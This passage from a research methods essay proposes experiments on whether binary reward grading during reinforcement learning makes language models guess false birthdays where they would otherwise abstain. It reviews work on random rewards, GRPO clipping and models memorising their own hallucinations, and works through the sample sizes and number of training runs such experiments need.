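Reinforcement learning can change a model even when the reward carries no information about its answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and gave each response a point with 50% probability, regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

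Qwen's existing habit of writing code partly explains the result. Before training, it wrote Python in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were right about 61% of the time, compared with 35% or less for the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its responses contained code. Llama and OLMo2 models, which had no such useful habit, mostly gained little or got worse.

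Shao and colleagues trace the change to clipping, GRPO's cap on each update. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while one with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%. On average, random rewards push both tokens up as often as down, but the cap lets behaviour that is already common increase more. When they removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, depending on the random seed.

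Other researchers disagree about the mechanism. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful, and they also found gains in Llama and QwQ models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, calls the question open but reports some support for that idea. Given the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

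Random rewards also help on newly generated problems, so memorised test answers can't explain all of the improvement. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) even replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised an OLMo-2 model's accuracy on real test problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

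Suppose the supervised version in the birthday experiment answers 70% of the training questions and abstains on 30%. Clipping might make the more common behaviour even more common, so the model would guess more often even though no one had rewarded guessing. A researcher who compared only the supervised and binary versions would attribute the whole increase to binary grading.

For example, the supervised version might give a false date for 40% of the missing birthdays, the random version for 50% and the binary version for 60%. Binary grading would then have raised the rate by 20 percentage points over the supervised version, but only 10 of those would depend on which answers were rewarded.

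Shuffling the binary grader's scores among the responses to each question makes a closer comparison than assigning scores by coin flip. If the grader gives a point to two of eight responses, the shuffled version also gives a point to two of them, chosen at random. Questions on which every response scores 0 produce no update in either version, whereas with coin flips the model would also learn from those questions.

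Random rewards can also change the effect of temperature. Chen, Li and colleagues found that clipping makes a model's responses less varied, so sampling at temperature 1 might cause fewer errors after training than before. The base model's decoding results therefore can't replace those of the trained versions.

### Measuring knowledge again after post-training

Counting how often a birthday appears in the pretraining text measures the model's exposure to it, but not the model's knowledge after post-training. Post-training can improve a model's recall of facts, as binary grading probably did for Llama in the KARL experiments. It can also teach a model falsehoods that the model itself generated.

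In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this in six open models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a response could earn a point even if its reasoning contained a false statement. The researchers collected false statements from rewarded responses, turned them into multiple-choice questions, and tested versions of the model saved before and after each response was rewarded.

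On average, the models became 4.83 percentage points more likely to choose the false statement. For false statements about questions left out of training, the increase was 0.17 points. It made almost no difference whether the model had corrected itself later in its reasoning, and a weak KL penalty reduced the effect by only about half a point. The effect was strongest on questions the model rarely got right, which in the birthday experiment might be questions about dates stated only once.

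Abstention changed too. When one of the options was "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 points less often after training had reinforced the false statement. A model might therefore stop abstaining on a question because it now recalls a wrong answer, not because it has become more willing to guess. (Multiple-choice tests can't show how often it would volunteer that answer unprompted.)

Atmakuru and Goyal compared questions used in training with questions that weren't, using one kind of reward. Their results don't show whether the false memories form only when the reward depends on correct answers. Random scores would also reinforce some responses containing false statements, and might leave the model with just as many false memories.

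Each version should be told to answer every test question with its best guess, both before and after post-training. If the binary version gives more false dates but its accuracy when told to guess hasn't changed, a loss of correct knowledge can't explain the increase. The researchers should also check whether particular wrong dates have become more likely, because a model's accuracy can stay the same while it assigns much higher probability to its wrong answers.

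The main analysis should keep the four groups assigned before pretraining, rather than compare only the birthdays that each version doesn't know after training. If binary grading helps the model recall the easier dates, its remaining unknown dates will be harder on average than those of the random version, making that comparison unfair. The analysis should also report forced accuracy alongside the results.

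### How many questions and how many training runs

Suppose the researchers want to distinguish an error rate of 60% from one of 50%. They use a 5% significance level and want 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size in 80% of experiments. The number of questions per cell is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5\,]}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385.$$

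Detecting a 10-point interaction takes roughly 770 questions per cell. This is about twice as many as detecting a single 10-point difference, because an interaction compares two differences and each adds noise. The proposed text supplies 2,500 test birthdays at each level of exposure, which is more than enough.

But asking one binary model and one random model 385 questions can show only that those two models differ. Two binary models trained with different random seeds might differ just as much. A claim about the effect of binary grading has to hold across training runs, so the relevant sample size is the number of runs.

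Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true error rate between runs of the same kind. With $R$ runs of each kind and $n$ questions per run, the variance of the difference between two kinds of training is

$$\frac{2}{R}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right),$$

where $p$ is the error rate. More questions reduce only the second term in the brackets. The table shows how many runs of each kind the researchers would need to detect the same 10-point difference, using a t-test on the error rates of the runs.

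| Standard deviation between runs | Runs of each kind, 385 questions | Runs of each kind, 3,850 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 3 |
| 5 points | 7 | 6 |
| 10 points | 18 | 17 |

Ten times as many questions saves one run at most.

The best available guide to $\tau$ is the work by Mao and colleagues, who repeated each condition at least 16 times in their main experiments. In one condition, 16 runs with random rewards gained 13.7 points on average and the best gained 43.5, so the standard deviation was at least 8 points. In another, the average gain was 4.5 points and the largest was 66.5, so the standard deviation was at least 16 points. If $\tau$ were that large, the birthday experiment would need more than 40 runs of each kind. These were maths tests, though, and guessing about birthdays may vary less between runs. A pilot with five or six runs would give a rough estimate of $\tau$.

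Each repetition should start with a new pretrained model, or the result would apply to only one pretrained model. Seven repetitions would require seven pretraining runs and 28 post-training runs, which is feasible with models of around 100 million parameters. Comparing the binary and random versions of the same pretrained model would remove some of the variation between runs.

Decoding is easier to test because the same trained model can answer each question at every temperature. Asking more questions helps us tell whether greedy decoding helps one particular model, but we again need more training runs to tell whether it generally helps models trained with binary grading.

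With 60 cells, some differences will look significant by chance, so the researchers should name the main comparison in advance. That comparison is between binary and random scores on missing birthdays, with greedy decoding.

### The nearest existing experiments

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the knowledge part of this experiment. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people with shared facts and continued training three existing models on text that mentioned a fact more often for one person than for the other. Averaged over three random seeds, all three models increasingly favoured the person they had seen with that fact more often as the imbalance grew through five levels. The models had to choose between the two people and couldn't abstain, and no version received a reward.

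| Study | What it varied | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and Kearns | Share of facts seen once | Rewards; a constant number of distinct facts |
| Tong and colleagues | Relative frequency of invented facts | Rewards and abstention |
| Jha and colleagues | Score for abstaining | Exposure to facts; random rewards |
| Gao and colleagues | Supervised examples and several rewards | Exposure to facts; random rewards; repeated runs |
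| Che and colleagues | Reward signal from hard questions | Exposure to facts; random rewards |
| Atmakuru and Goyal | Whether a question was in training | Other scoring rules |
| Mao and colleagues | Random or correct rewards, and the starting model | Recall of facts; abstention |

Tong and colleagues also describe two kinds of error that an experiment with random birthdays would miss. A model may have learned something false, or a misleading detail in the question may make it answer wrongly even though it has learned the right fact. Researchers could add the first kind by stating a wrong birthday in some biographies. To add the second, they would need questions with several clues, such as those about pairs of scientists.

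### From small models to frontier models

A small model may be too weak to respond to reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues used rewards for correct answers to train two saved versions of OLMo-2, both of which started at 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic. The best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. Since the same reward can affect even models with equal scores so differently, a result from a model with 100 million parameters may not hold for one a thousand times larger.

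Repeating the experiment at three or four model sizes would show whether the gap between binary and random scores grows or shrinks with size. Larger models may need fewer repetitions to learn a fact, so it would make sense to compare models of different sizes at equal forced accuracy as well as at equal exposure.

Models also differ in how readily they answer before training begins. Che and colleagues found that when the prompt offered a way to abstain, their 7-billion-parameter model answered only 51% of the questions it could answer, compared with 91% when it didn't. They expect training to push a model towards refusal when its score is negative, and they note that with a penalty of 1, at least 33 of the more than 36 frontier models in a 2025 test would have had negative scores. More recent leading models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, have clearly positive scores on the current version of that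 test, so the risk may be lower for them.

Frontier developers also combine many rewards. A model might receive binary scores for maths and code, ratings from a preference model for conversation, and separate rewards for refusing dangerous requests. Some rewards change during training. For example, Zhang and colleagues propose a reward for refusing that depends on how often the model succeeds at the question and falls when refusals risk becoming too common. A small experiment could imitate part of this mixture by training a model with binary grading only on arithmetic, then asking it for birthdays. If it guessed more dates than a model trained with shuffled arithmetic scores, the habit of guessing would have spread from arithmetic, where it may be harmless.

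Developers rarely disclose all their training text, and text alone can teach a model to abstain. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model trained in a single stage on synthetic text. The model abstained on 67% of subjects outside the set used to generate that text, compared with 20% of subjects inside it. OLMoE, an open model with more conventional training, abstained on only 7% of the outside subjects.

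Search tools make training exposure a weaker measure of what a model knows. A model that never saw a birthday in training can look it up, and an error may then mean that it didn't search, found the wrong person or misread the page. To cover these cases, the experiment would need to vary whether a searchable collection contains the birthday. The researchers would also have to log each search to distinguish a date the model invented from one it copied from a bad source.

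### What developers could do with saved checkpoints

A developer could test its own model without invented people by taking the checkpoint saved just before reinforcement learning and repeating that stage with the original prompts, varying only the rewards. One set of copies would get the original rewards, another would get a penalty for errors and a third would get shuffled rewards. Comparing the copies trained on the original rewards would show how much runs vary, which outsiders can't estimate from the single released model.

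If the original stage mixed several rewards, the developer could leave out or shuffle one at a time. The developer could also search its pretraining text to count roughly how often the facts in the test questions appear, and use those counts for real people and events in place of the four levels of exposure.

Repeating the whole stage many times would be expensive for a frontier model. Short branches from the checkpoint might be enough for a first look, since abstention fell to zero early in Gao and colleagues' training with binary scores. But short branches could miss changes in behaviour that happen much later, as they did in Che and colleagues' larger model. A developer could run many short branches to estimate the variation and continue a few to the end.

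The training logs would help even without new runs. They contain the model's sampled responses and their scores, so the developer could count how often a lucky guess earned a point, how often the grader accepted a false answer and how often, if ever, the model answered "I don't know".

Outsiders can do the same kind of work on open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. Mao and colleagues did this with OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and SmolLM2, but they tested maths. A good first step would be to ask those models factual questions, with "I don't know" as a possible answer, because this would take less compute than pretraining new models on invented biographies.
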